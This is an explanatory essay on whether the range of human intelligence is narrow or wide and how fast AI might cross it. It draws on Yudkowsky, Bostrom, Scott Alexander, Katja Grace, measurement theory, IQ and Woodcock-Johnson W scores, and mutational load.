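# How wide the range of human intelligence is, and how standards shift as AI passes each human level

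## What is claimed about the human range and about moving goalposts

The human range is the distance between the weakest and the best human performance on a stated measure, such as a chess rating or a score in a mathematics competition. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether this range is large or small compared with the differences between humans and animals, or between humans and other possible minds. The answer affects forecasts, because a machine that keeps improving must eventually pass through the human range, and a narrow range suggests that it will do so quickly. Observers often drop a test of intelligence, or choose a stronger human for comparison, soon after a machine reaches the level they had named. Writers disagree about whether this is evasion or a reasonable correction.

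Much of the first dispute goes back to two drawings in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI. The first is a horizontal line with "Village Idiot" at the left end and "Einstein" at the right, which he offers as the scale of everyday life, where people deal only with other people. The second is a longer line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end, and the two humans almost touching. Yudkowsky argues that the two humans belong close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ only by small adjustments to the same design. He adds that a chimpanzee could not tell them apart.

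Yudkowsky puts minds such as the "Jupiter Brain", an imagined computer the size of a planet, in the long empty stretch on the right. He concedes that his examples come from science fiction and that arguing from fiction is a fallacy. He still thinks reading science fiction is useful because it breaks the habit of treating the smartest known human as the end of the scale.

Yudkowsky recalls that Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, disagreed with the second drawing and told him that Einstein "should be way off on the right." This was at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. A blogger's account of the event, Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006), lists Hofstadter as the second speaker and counts him among the less hostile sceptics, but the source for the remark is Yudkowsky.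 Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had come across the idea of a Jupiter Brain, a hypothetical planet-sized computer, at the age of twelve. Another explanation is that neither line has a unit, and two people can be close together on a measure of brain design but far apart on a measure of achievement in physics.

Yudkowsky also credits Carl Shulman, another writer on AI, with noticing that some academics seem to use an unstated scale of intelligence. The scale rises in even steps from a mouse to a chimpanzee, the "village idiot", an average human, a college professor, a "transhuman" (a person enhanced beyond natural human limits) and then Einstein, who ranks above the enhanced human.

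### From the drawing to a forecast

If the two human marks nearly coincide, as in the second drawing, a machine that improves until it reaches the lowest human level will soon pass the best. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrates this with dates. A forecaster using the everyday scale might expect AI to reach the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's scale, the same machine could match the average person on January 1st, 2040, and Einstein on January 2nd. Alexander had found this convincing when he first heard it. He returned to it because Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, had collected cases such as chess, in which programs took decades to progress from poor human play to the best.

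The best-known version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which compares progress in AI to a railway journey on which superhuman intelligence is the next stop after human-level intelligence, a short way down the track. The train "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station" (p. 5 of the 2016 paperback). This passage treats the human level as a single point and does not mention differences between people, which Bostrom discusses later. Brundage (2015), in a review of the book titled *Taking superintelligence seriously*, points to page 70, where Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that the difference between the "village idiot" and Einstein is probably smaller than that between Einstein and a superintelligence. Bostrom writes that a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds" once one drops the human point of view.

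A year after the book, Bostrom's talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015) combined the two images. In the talk, AI starts at zero and reaches the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, a chimpanzee after many more, and the lowest human level after more still. Then, "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", the string theorist who stands in for Einstein. The book's version is qualified with "might" and "likely", and the talk's line about the train still includes "likely", but the line about Witten has no qualifier.

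Besides a narrow range, this forecast requires that nothing at the human level slow a machine down. The usual argument for this is that the limits on human thought are accidents of biology. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book on the subject, calls human ability "a narrow, accidental, temporary marker" and attributes it to such things as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. According to Bostrom's talk, a neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 100 metres a second at most, and in computers at up to the speed of light. Computers can also be as large as a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a head.

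Both drawings also assume that minds can be ranked in a single order from less to more intelligent. The paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) points out that even predictions of exponential growth can depend on this assumption, because without such an order, intelligence cannot be the quantity that grows.

### Terms

The human range is described by its lowest, average, expert and best levels, each defined for a specific task and group of people. Among people who play chess, the lowest level is a player who loses to a two-move checkmate, and the average is a middling casual player who knows the rules and sees simple threats. The expert level is a professional with an international title, and the best is the reigning world champion. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives conservative figures for the two ends, about 800 points for a beginner and 2800 for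 the world champion on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. The choice of group matters a great deal, because a group of all living humans includes people in a coma, which reduces the lowest level on almost any task to zero.

A machine reaches *human parity* when it matches a stated human level on a stated set of tasks. A chess program that wins half its games against average club players has reached parity with them, but only at chess. Some definitions are far more demanding. In a survey of AI experts, Bostrom and a colleague defined human-level as able to do almost any job at least as well as an adult human, though they didn't specify which adult. The *crossing time* for a task is the time between the first machine to perform at a low human level and the first to surpass the best human.

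*Competence* is how well someone performs a task now. A retired club chess player who beats a ten-year-old every week is more competent than the child. *Learning rate* is how much performance improves with each unit of practice. If a hundred hours of lessons add 200 points to the child's rating and 20 to the retired player's, the child has the higher learning rate. Comparing people by competence alone mixes talent with training, so a talented person may score low because they never had a lesson.

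The *AI effect* is observers' tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. For example, someone who admired chess as one of the highest forms of thought might call it mere calculation after a program beats the champion. *Moving the goalposts* means offering a criterion as sufficient, then replacing it after it has been met. A critic does this by saying that any machine able to pass a bar examination is intelligent, then asking for a victory in court as soon as one passes.

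The word "sufficient" narrows that definition. Bostrom recalls that early sceptics of AI liked to say "No machine could ever do X!", and that researchers answered by building small programs that did X. One of these, the Logic Theorist, proved most of the theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. A sceptic who had called such proofs impossible for a machine was wrong. If he went on to name some other feat, he moved the goalposts only if he had earlier said that proving theorems would settle the question. Many claims about what machines will never do make no such commitment, so a speaker can be wrong repeatedly without moving the goalposts.

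### Three separate claims

Arguments over the two drawings tend to run three claims together:

- the human range is small on some absolute measure;
- AI will cross it quickly;
- observers will misjudge AI while it crosses.

The claim about size concerns people, the claim about speed concerns engineering, and the claim about misjudgement concerns observers of AI. Each could be true while the other two were false.

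Size and speed are the easiest to confuse, because the time machines take to cross the human range equals its width divided by their rate of progress. A narrow range can therefore take a long time to cross if progress is slow. AI Impacts distinguishes performance from development effort, meaning the difficulty of building a machine that performs at a given level, and a small gain in performance may take a great deal of effort. The similarity of human brains doesn't show that machines will cross the range quickly either. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* observes that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, and that AI passed the level of the dead years ago without quickly surpassing the living. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks that AI research could one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, and that human intelligence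 may face the same wall. Machines might then linger in a narrow range, because they would hit the wall at about the point where people did.

The opposite case, in which the human range is wide but AI crosses it quickly, is just as coherent. Alexander imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the "village idiot" 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200, so the human range covers 150 of the 200 points. A project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's 20 points would have advanced by 4 points a year. At that pace, it would need more than 37 years to cross the human range, but if the pace rose a hundredfold, it would need only four and a half months. Alexander thinks such a speedup is possible. If evolution made humans so much more intelligent than other animals in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, much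 as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen.

AI that improves AI could also lead to the same result. Bostrom quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good starts with a machine already above the best human, so we can infer little from his argument about how AI would cross the human range. Bostrom's own model allows AI to drive its own improvement earlier. In Grace's summary of the model (*Superintelligence 6*, 2014), machine intelligence passes the human level and later reaches a "crossover", after which most of the inputs to further growth come from the AI itself. A crossover inside the human range would shorten the time AI takes to cross it, however wide the range is.

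People can misjudge how far AI has come even when the human range is wide and progress is slow. This would happen if programs took fifty years to advance from the lowest human level in some profession to the best, while the public stopped counting each new ability as a sign of intelligence. Conversely, if researchers had chosen a set of tests beforehand and scored people at every level on them, the tests would correctly measure a machine's progress even if it crossed a tiny range overnight.

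Bostrom's own argument links the size of the human range to misjudgement of AI progress, which may be why readers merge the claims. A participant in Grace's reading group on the book took pages 69 and 70 to include the point that people may be biased against noticing growth in systems that seem dumb. The everyday scale has no marks below the "village idiot", so an observer who uses it still sees a program as "dumb" after it advances from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee. When the program then reaches the human range, the observer is surprised because the scale did not show its approach, though the program may have improved at a steady rate throughout.

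The answers matter because they determine how much warning people get between AI that is useful and AI that is beyond any human. During that interval, companies put imperfect systems to work, accidents reveal faults while the systems are still weak enough for people to correct them, and lawmakers have something concrete to regulate. A generation could learn from this experience if AI took fifty years to cross the human range, but a one-day crossing would leave nothing to learn from. Alexander calls that prospect disorienting and, if the AI's goals conflict with human ones, dangerous. People can also waste a long interval by discounting every advance. The warning can be shorter than the crossing, because AI may not be useful at the lowest human level. A cheap program may be worth using at that level to sort mail, but nobody wants one for surgery until it reaches the expert level, and by then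 it has crossed most of the range.

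## Why the same range can look wide or narrow

The distance between two minds on a line is meaningful only for some kinds of scale. The usual classification of scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946). A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years studying whether human sensation can be measured, and its members ended up disagreeing about what "measurement" meant. Stevens replied that measuring is assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and that different rules produce four kinds of scale.

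A nominal scale uses numbers only as labels, like those on football shirts. An *ordinal scale* gives only the order of things. The hardness scale for minerals is ordinal, so the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. An interval scale has equal steps, but its zero is set by convention. A day at 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as warm as a day at 10, because in Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68 and 50. A *ratio scale* has equal steps and a true zero. Length is measured on a ratio scale, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank in any unit.

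Stevens classifies scales by how much the numbers can be changed while the scale still serves its purpose. A ratio scale allows only multiplication by a constant, as in converting inches to feet. An interval scale also allows adding a constant, so that x becomes ax + b. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves the order, such as squaring positive numbers. Squaring turns 2, 3 and 4, which are equally spaced, into 4, 9 and 16, which have gaps of 5 and 7. If intelligence has only an ordinal scale, then "the gap between the two humans is smaller than the gap between the human and the chimpanzee" is neither true nor false. Both of Yudkowsky's drawings depend on such a comparison.

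### What an IQ score can and cannot show

An IQ score comes from a ranking. A test publisher gives the test to a large sample, compares each raw score with those of other people of the same age, and assigns numbers so that the scores form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. A score of 130 therefore means that someone did better than about 98 per cent of people their age, whether the high scorers solved slightly harder problems than everyone else or vastly harder ones.

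Scoring height the way we score IQ would hide how much people's heights differ. Suppose that men average 175 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7. A man of 189 centimetres would have a "height quotient" of 130, and a man of 161 centimetres would have one of 70. The first quotient is nearly double the second, though the first man is only 17 per cent taller. The trees in a forest could have the same quotients even if some were ten times as tall as others. We can measure height directly to find out how large the differences are, but for intelligence we usually have only the quotient.

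Psychologists have long disputed whether IQ points are equal in size. The first chapter of Thorndike's 1927 book on measuring intelligence has a section headed "Arbitrariness of units". Stevens thought that psychologists assess intelligence on "ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales". Strictly, ordinal scales don't permit averages and standard deviations, which need equal steps, but Stevens saw no point in banning them because they often lead to useful results. He warned that these statistics are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal.

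If ability follows a bell curve, then IQ scoring recovers its true spacing, and equal steps in score are equal steps in ability. That assumption could be right or wrong, since height roughly follows a bell curve and income does not. IQ scores can't be used to test this, because test publishers fit them to a bell curve. A school that admits the top tenth of applicants needs only their order, but measuring how far Einstein stands from an average person requires the true spacing.

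Stevens also explained why psychologists rarely look for a true zero. He thought that most of the human attributes they measure are large compared with the differences between people, much like everyday temperatures. A range from −10 to 35 degrees Celsius covers all the weather many people ever meet, but measured from absolute zero, the top is only 17 per cent above the bottom. Yudkowsky's second drawing shows the same idea. Stevens mentioned it only in passing, without measurements, and nobody could check it without a zero for intelligence.

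### The same facts with the gaps reversed

Even a scale with a true zero would not settle whether the human range is wide or narrow. Alexander's invented "Zoological IQ" gives the chimpanzee 20, the lowest human level 50 and Einstein 200. Suppose these scores are the number of problems each solves in an hour. One could also report the same performances as hours per problem.

| Measure | Chimpanzee | Lowest human | Einstein | Gap from chimpanzee to lowest human | Gap from lowest human to Einstein |
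|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems per hour | 20 | 50 | 200 | 30 | 150 |
| Hours per problem | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.015 |

The gap between the lowest human and Einstein is five times the gap between the chimpanzee and the lowest human when measured in problems per hour, but only half as large when measured in hours per problem. Both measures are ratio scales, and neither is more correct. Someone who has a fixed list of problems and pays by the hour would save 108 seconds per problem by replacing the chimpanzee with the lowest human, and only another 54 by replacing the lowest human with Einstein. Someone who wants as many solutions as possible in a fixed time would gain far more from the second replacement.

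Comparing ratios removes this reversal. The lowest human is 2.5 times as fast as the chimpanzee, and Einstein is four times as fast as the lowest human, however the speeds are stated. But ratios depend on where the scale puts zero. If a score of 15 meant no ability, we would have to subtract 15 from each score, which gives 5, 35 and 185. The lowest human would then have seven times the chimpanzee's ability, and Einstein only 5.3 times the lowest human's.

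Alexander met the same difficulty with real figures in his Slate Star Codex post, which uses the encephalization quotient, a comparison of an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice have a quotient of 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if one subtracts (5 against 2), but smaller if one divides (a factor of three against a factor of five). Alexander says he doesn't know which to use. He also observes that two kinds of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do. That is true in tonnes, but if one counts doublings in size, the two whales are almost identical and the bacterium and elephant are far apart.

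So "the human range is narrow" is an unfinished sentence until someone names the unit, and says whether they are subtracting or dividing.

### Candidate units

In Alexander's summary of Yudkowsky's position, the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial on any objective measure, whether evolutionary work, neurons, brain structure or performance. But these measures don't agree as well as that summary implies.

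The human range looks narrowest when measured by evolutionary time. The ancestors of mice split from those of chimpanzees and humans more than ten times as long ago as chimpanzees and humans split from each other, and all living people share far more recent ancestors. But evolutionary time doesn't measure how strongly natural selection acted on brains. It also can't be used to rank chimpanzees between mice and humans, or Einstein above his neighbours, because all of them have been evolving for the same length of time.

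Brain size gives a wider range. In a sample of 46 European-American men that Alexander cites, volumes ran from 1050 to 1500 cubic centimetres, and he gives 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. The smallest human brain in the sample is 550 cubic centimetres larger than the largest chimpanzee brain, or 2.1 times its size. The largest human brain is 450 cubic centimetres larger than the smallest, or 1.4 times its size. Alexander expects most harmful mutations to affect how well a brain works for its size, which volume doesn't measure, so he thinks volume understates how much people differ in intelligence.

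Measuring errors instead of successes can make a small gap look large. If a poor proofreader catches 90 per cent of mistakes, a good one 99 and the best 99.9, the first gap is nine percentage points and the second only 0.9, so improvement seems to have almost stopped. Yet each proofreader misses a tenth as many mistakes as the one before. Error rates also depend on how hard the test is, and they give a missed comma the same weight as a missed decimal point in a drug dose.

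Output, such as the number of scientific discoveries, has a true zero, but we can't infer ability from it without knowing how the two are related. Einstein may have been only slightly more able than his colleagues, in a field where slight advantages have enormous effects, or he may have been vastly more able and made proportionally more discoveries. If ability has no unit, these accounts describe the same facts, and no observation could distinguish them. Output also depends on luck, because one of a dozen equally good scientists may happen to choose the approach that works.

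Computing power is a natural unit for comparing machines. A commenter on the Slate Star Codex post points out that early chess programs examined every chain of moves to a certain depth. Each extra move ahead multiplied the work, so an exponential rise in computing power produced only a steady rise in depth. A range that is modest in moves ahead is therefore enormous in computing power. The computing power needed also depends on the method, and can fall sharply when a programmer finds a better one. Strong human players avoid most of the work by ignoring most chains of moves. The unit is of little use for comparing people, since human brains are all roughly the same machine.

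Development effort, measured in years or in researchers' working hours, is the unit closest to what forecasters want, but it reveals the least about people. This is because the effort needed to raise a program from the lowest human level to the best depends on the methods, computers and data available at the time. The human range could therefore be decades wide in one period and months wide in another without any change in people.

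### Thurstone's search for zero

The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone believed he could find a true zero for intelligence from test scores alone. He began, in *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests* (1925), by placing children of different ages and the questions they answer on one scale. He assumed that ability at each age follows a bell curve. A question that half of seven-year-olds answer correctly then sits at the seven-year-old average, and one that 16 per cent get right sits one standard deviation above it.

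Eight-year-olds answer many of the same questions, which links the two groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 79 per cent of eight-year-olds pass the first question and 50 per cent pass the second. The questions are one standard deviation apart for the seven-year-olds, but only 0.8 apart for the eight-year-olds. Since the distance between the questions is the same for both groups, ability among the eight-year-olds must be 1.25 times as spread out. Their average sits at the second question, one unit above the seven-year-old average. Thurstone could repeat this for each pair of ages to build a scale running through childhood.

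Thurstone's *The Absolute Zero in Intelligence Measurement* (1928) reported that this spread grew in a straight line as the average rose with age. Thurstone extended the line down to the point where the spread would vanish, and took that point as zero. In the invented example, the spread rises by 0.25 for each unit of the average, so it vanishes four units below the seven-year-old average. Seven-year-olds would then have 4 units of intelligence and eight-year-olds 5, and it would make sense to call the older children 25 per cent more intelligent. Thurstone also claimed that the method gave the age at which test intelligence begins.

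The step that leads to zero is weak. If nobody has any of an ability, people can't differ in it, but people can be alike in something they all have, as nearly everyone has ten fingers. The line also extends well below the ages at which any child can take a test, and it depends on Thurstone's initial assumption of a bell curve.

### Children and adults on one scale

A later method gives up the search for zero and looks only for equal steps. It comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. In his model, a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the difference between the person's ability and the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. The Woodcock-Johnson, an American battery of intelligence and school tests, reports such a measure as its W score. Individual Psychometrics' *Relative Proficiency*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the formula for the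 chance p that a person of ability A answers a question of difficulty D:

p = 1 / (1 + 9^((D − A)/20))

A person whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of success. An advantage of 10 W points raises the chance to 75 per cent, and 20 points raises it to 90. These chances correspond to odds of 1 to 1, 3 to 1 and 9 to 1. W points are equal in the sense that every additional 10 points triples the odds of success, anywhere on the scale.

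The fourth edition of the battery is based on data from 7,416 Americans aged from 2 to over 90 (LaForte, McGrew and Schrank, 2014, *WJ IV Technical Abstract*). The figures below for ages 5 to 17 come from formulas in *WJ-IV W_score functions*, an unsigned spreadsheet that fits curves to the norms in that edition's technical manual.

| Age | Average W score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 452 | 14.4 |
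| 7 | 479 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 500 | 10.2 |
| 13 | 511 | 9.4 |
| 17 | 519 | 10.3 |
| Adult | 520 | 10.5 |

Growth is fast at first and then nearly stops. An adult with an IQ of 70, two standard deviations below average, scores 499, about the same as an average ten-year-old. By this measure, adults from three standard deviations below average to three above, about 99.7% of all adults, span 63 points. That is nearly as much as the 68 points the average person gains between age five and adulthood, which is hard to reconcile with two marks that almost touch.

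Fifteen IQ points correspond to 14.4 W points at age five and 9.4 at thirteen, so if W points are equal units, the size of an IQ point changes with age. The spread in W units also shrinks between those ages while the average rises, which is the opposite of Thurstone's pattern. Extending this trend in W units would put the point of no variation above the thirteen-year-olds' average.

The W scale can also show why one test makes people look alike and another makes them look far apart. Two adults who score 500 and 540 are 40 points apart whatever question they answer, but the difference in their chances of success depends on how hard the question is. On an easy question of difficulty 460, their chances are 98.8 and 99.98 per cent. On a question of difficulty 520, they are 10 and 90 per cent. On one of difficulty 580, both fail almost every time.

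The spreadsheet's author goes further and calls W a ratio scale, like temperature measured from absolute zero, on which one person can score a meaningful percentage higher than another. The formula doesn't support this, because the underlying ability scale has no lowest value and the designers added 500 only for convenience, to give an average ten-year-old a score of 500. An average adult scores 520, which is 4 per cent higher, but if the designers had added 100 instead, the adult would score 20 per cent higher than the child. Whichever number is added, the adult's odds of answering any given question correctly are nine times the child's.

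The growth curves also depend partly on judgement. *WJ V Technical Abstract* (LaForte, Dailey and McGrew, 2025) describes how the makers of the fifth edition checked each curve against the shape they expected from theory and adjusted it where necessary. When the expected shape conflicted with the scores in the sample, they favoured the shape. This is defensible, since any sample is imperfect, but it means that the distances between ages partly reflect the test makers' expectations. No chimpanzee has a W score, so the scale can compare adults with children but not with the animals in either drawing.

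### Why people may see the range as wide

Yudkowsky thinks the everyday drawing comes from knowing only a narrow range of minds. In his account, people deal almost entirely with other humans, judge each case against the range they know, and notice fine differences among familiar things.

The psychologist Allen Parducci developed a theory of the middle step, called range-frequency theory, in the 1960s. According to the theory, a person's rating of something is a weighted average of its position between the lowest and highest cases the person has in mind and its rank among those cases. The rating is wR + (1 − w)F, where R is the position in the range, F is the share of cases that rank lower, and w is the weight on the range.

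Alexander's invented scores show how much the range alone could change how spread out people seem. For someone who thinks only of humans, the range runs from 50 to 200 and people fill all of it. Adding a mouse at 10 reduces their share to 79 per cent, and then adding an imagined machine at 2000 reduces it to less than 8 per cent. Nobody's score has changed, but the everyday drawing now looks something like Yudkowsky's. Rank has the opposite effect. If someone has a hundred people and two animals in mind, the people still occupy nearly all the ranks, so that person's ratings would still spread them out.

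Parducci and others tested the theory on simple things such as the sizes of squares. Applying it to judgements of intelligence across species and machines is conjecture, and so is the whole chain as an explanation of why people draw the line as they do. The first step is mostly fact, though farmers and zookeepers are exceptions. Psychologists have good evidence for the last step with faces, since people generally tell faces from their own ethnic group apart more easily than faces from other groups. That the same holds for minds is a guess. It would be easy to design an experiment in which one group rates only people, another rates people and animals, and both then mark a mouse, a chimpanzee and two humans on a line.

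Even a positive result would not settle how wide the range is. A person who rates two colleagues as far apart may only be fitting the scale to the people being compared, without believing that the gap is large in absolute terms. Fine distinctions can also be accurate, as when a wine taster notices real differences between two bottles. The chimpanzee that can't tell Einstein from his neighbour may lack the ability to perceive the differences between them.

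### Whether there is a line at all

All of this assumes that minds differ along one dimension. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless goals and environments, and a mind can be good with some and hopeless with others. To get one number, someone has to sort the tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. They write that one reasonable scheme may yield a score of 3.56 and another equally reasonable scheme a very different score.

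The tasks people choose as tests of intelligence favour humans. People can't detect electrical fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation, and no one takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than most people at others that look easy. On their view, a system can make bizarre mistakes without being far below humans, or score high on an IQ test without having reached their level.

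The weights matter a great deal for such a system. Suppose a person scores 60 on one task and 50 on another, and a machine scores 100 and 10. With equal weights, both average 55. If the first task counts for 70 per cent, the machine scores higher, by 73 to 57. If it counts for 30 per cent, the person does, by 53 to 37. One mind ranks above another under every weighting only if it does at least as well on every task. Even Einstein would not rank above a mouse under every weighting, because a mouse has a better sense of smell.

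Tasks aren't independent. Following instructions, keeping several things in mind and noticing patterns all help in mathematics, law and car repair. If many tasks depend on the same few sub-skills, someone who improves at those will get better at most of the tasks at once, and one number can summarise a good deal of their ability across them.

The choice of weights, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel call arbitrary, made hardly any difference to how people ranked on the Woodcock-Johnson, because people who do well on one of its tests tend to do well on the others. The general score in the fourth edition is a weighted sum of seven tests, including vocabulary, number series and story recall, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation across the tests as possible. LaForte and colleagues report that when the makers of the fifth edition re-examined the data, they found that counting all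 the tests equally gave almost exactly the same ranking, and they dropped the unequal weights.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this. They allow that skill at IQ puzzles may correlate with some broader set of abilities in humans, but that correlation is within "one species" and need not hold for machines. A chess program that beats every grandmaster still can't find its way to city hall. A broadly trained system's abilities may well be more closely linked than this, because they share sub-skills, but measuring how closely would require scores from many systems on many tasks. The objection rules out a human range for intelligence in general unless someone can defend a set of weights. It doesn't apply to the range on a stated task such as chess, where results rank the players.

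## The argument that people are alike because their brains are alike

Chess ratings rank players, but no such ranking runs from chimpanzees through people to machines that nobody has built. The shared-design argument gets round this by inferring the width of the human range from anatomy. It has four premises:

1. All human brains have the same parts, and all people have nearly the same genes.
2. A human brain differs in design far more from a chimpanzee's than from another human's.
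3. The more two brains differ in design, the more their owners differ in ability.
4. The more two minds differ in ability, the more work it takes to raise a machine from the level of one to the level of the other.

The first three premises imply that the human range is small next to the gap between chimpanzees and people. Adding the fourth implies that engineers will quickly take a machine across that range. Yudkowsky asserts only the first two outright, since he claims that the "village idiot" and Einstein are close "in the space of brain designs", but the forecast depends on all four. Katja Grace, who rejects the argument, writes in a post for AI Impacts that if it were right, AI would not spend years good enough to hold a job but not good enough to be promoted.

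### How far apart the designs are

Human brains have the same parts, but a chimpanzee also has every part that Yudkowsky lists. The list therefore can't show that two people are closer in design to each other than to a chimpanzee. Showing that requires some measure of how much designs differ.

Genes provide a crude measure of how alike people are. Two people differ at about one letter of DNA in a thousand, and a person and a chimpanzee at about one in eighty, which is roughly twelve times as many. This supports Yudkowsky's ordering. But any two people still differ at some three million letters, and counting letters gives the same weight to a change that does nothing as to one that disables a gene.

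The difference between the two species may also be simpler than it looks. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, the psychologists Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that the human brain is largely an ape brain that can store more information and pass more of it between its systems in a given time. Most regions of the human cortex are larger than in other primates. Even the prefrontal cortex, which researchers once thought was different in kind, seems to differ mainly in size. Humans spend longer before birth producing cortical neurons than other primates do, and natural selection could probably change the length of that period quite easily.

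If this is right, a modest change in design produced an enormous change in ability. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe how this could happen. To see that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse, a mind has to compare two relations among four things. If it has slightly too little capacity to hold all four, a small increase lets it make the comparison and build on the result. Children under five and apes often fail at such comparisons. Chimpanzees that have learned a token for "same" can succeed, apparently because the token uses less capacity than the relation it stands for.

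This is a problem for the premise that differences in ability reflect differences in design, because the gap between chimpanzees and humans was supposed to be its clearest example. Cantlon and Piantadosi make no argument about differences within a species, which may have other causes, so their work doesn't show that small differences in capacity put Einstein far beyond his neighbours. Their theory also has rivals that trace human intelligence to a single new ability, such as grammar or working out what other people are thinking.

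Brain volume gives a weak check on how the gap between a chimpanzee and the "village idiot" compares with the gap between the "village idiot" and Einstein. The two gaps in volume are similar in the sample that Alexander cites in his Slate Star Codex post, and he infers, with a question mark, that the "village idiot" might be about halfway between a chimpanzee and Einstein. However, nobody knows whether the man with the smallest brain in the sample was the least intelligent, or even below average.

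Brain volume is an even less reliable guide to intelligence across species, because larger bodies come with larger brains. The encephalization quotient corrects for body size, but the encyclopedia article *Cognition and Intelligence* gives dolphins a quotient of up to 4.5, compared with 1.5 to 3.0 for monkeys and apes. Ranking species by this quotient would put some dolphins above every ape. Crows and their relatives do about as well as monkeys on many tasks despite having far smaller brains, which Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute to how densely their neurons are packed.

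### Grace's broken machine

Grace accepts that human brains are nearly identical. She denies that this shows how hard it is to get from the weakest human intellect to the best, because the most intelligent people may just be better examples of the same design.

She asks the reader to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some reach a few hundred miles per hour, and others can barely move. A visitor is building a car that is not yet as fast as the slowest one in the yard. Because the cars in the yard are so similar, he concludes that once his own reaches two miles per hour, it will soon be very fast. But the slow cars are slow because a part, such as the fuel tank, is broken. They already contain almost all the design work of a fast car. A mechanic could fix one in an afternoon, whereas the visitor's car might need two centuries of engineering. Similarly, a severely impaired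 person's brain contains nearly everything that a gifted person's does, but a robot that performs at the impaired person's level does not.

AI Impacts makes the same point about machines in general. Breaking a random piece of a machine often makes it worse, but this doesn't show that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random piece would make it better.

A medical treatment can make a very large difference to a child's intelligence even if the doctor who prescribes it doesn't know how to design a brain. For example, people with phenylketonuria inherit two faulty copies of one gene and can't break down phenylalanine, a component of most protein. Without treatment, phenylalanine builds up and causes severe intellectual disability, but a baby who starts a special diet soon after birth usually grows up with normal intelligence.

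The objection weakens two premises. If a brain with one broken part performs far worse than an intact one, then brains of nearly the same design can differ greatly in ability. And if repairing that part restores the lost ability, the effort of the repair does not indicate how hard it would be to build a machine with the same ability.

### How harmful variants persist

Phenylketonuria is rare, and most people who are bad at mathematics have no such disease. Grace's objection applies to ordinary differences only if small faults are common. Mutational load, the harmful gene variants that each person carries, could make them common.

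Every child inherits its parents' variants and adds several dozen new mutations. Most have no effect, and a few do slight harm. Natural selection removes the harmful ones slowly, because their carriers leave slightly fewer children on average. Suppose that each person acquires U new harmful mutations, and that each variant has a chance s of disappearing per generation because of selection. If people carry n harmful variants on average, selection removes s × n of them per generation while mutation adds U. The number stops changing when the two are equal:

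n = U / s

With one new harmful mutation per person and a one per cent chance of removal, people carry 100 harmful variants on average. Some inherit more than others by luck. If the variants are rare and people inherit them independently, the standard deviation is the square root of the average, or 10, so nearly everyone carries between 80 and 120. If each variant took one point off a test score, two people at the ends of that range would score 40 points apart, though both have every part of the standard brain.

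The mutation rate, the strength of selection and the harm each variant does don't depend on how hard the brain was to design. Evolution could have found the design in a single lucky step or over a hundred million years, and the same values would produce the same spread of ability. We should therefore expect people to differ noticeably in ability whether AI is easy or hard to improve, and can infer little about AI from the fact that they do.

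If selection acts in proportion to harm, the average loss does not depend on how much harm each variant does. Variants that do twice the damage disappear twice as fast, so people carry half as many. The spread does grow, because a few large faults average out less evenly than many small ones. In the example above, doubling the harm per variant would raise the standard deviation from 10 points to about 14.

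Grace allows that the spread among people would be informative in one case, which is if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain. That could happen if most mutations acted like small changes to a setting, such as the number of neurons, which a designer could turn up as easily as down, rather than like a hole in a fuel tank.

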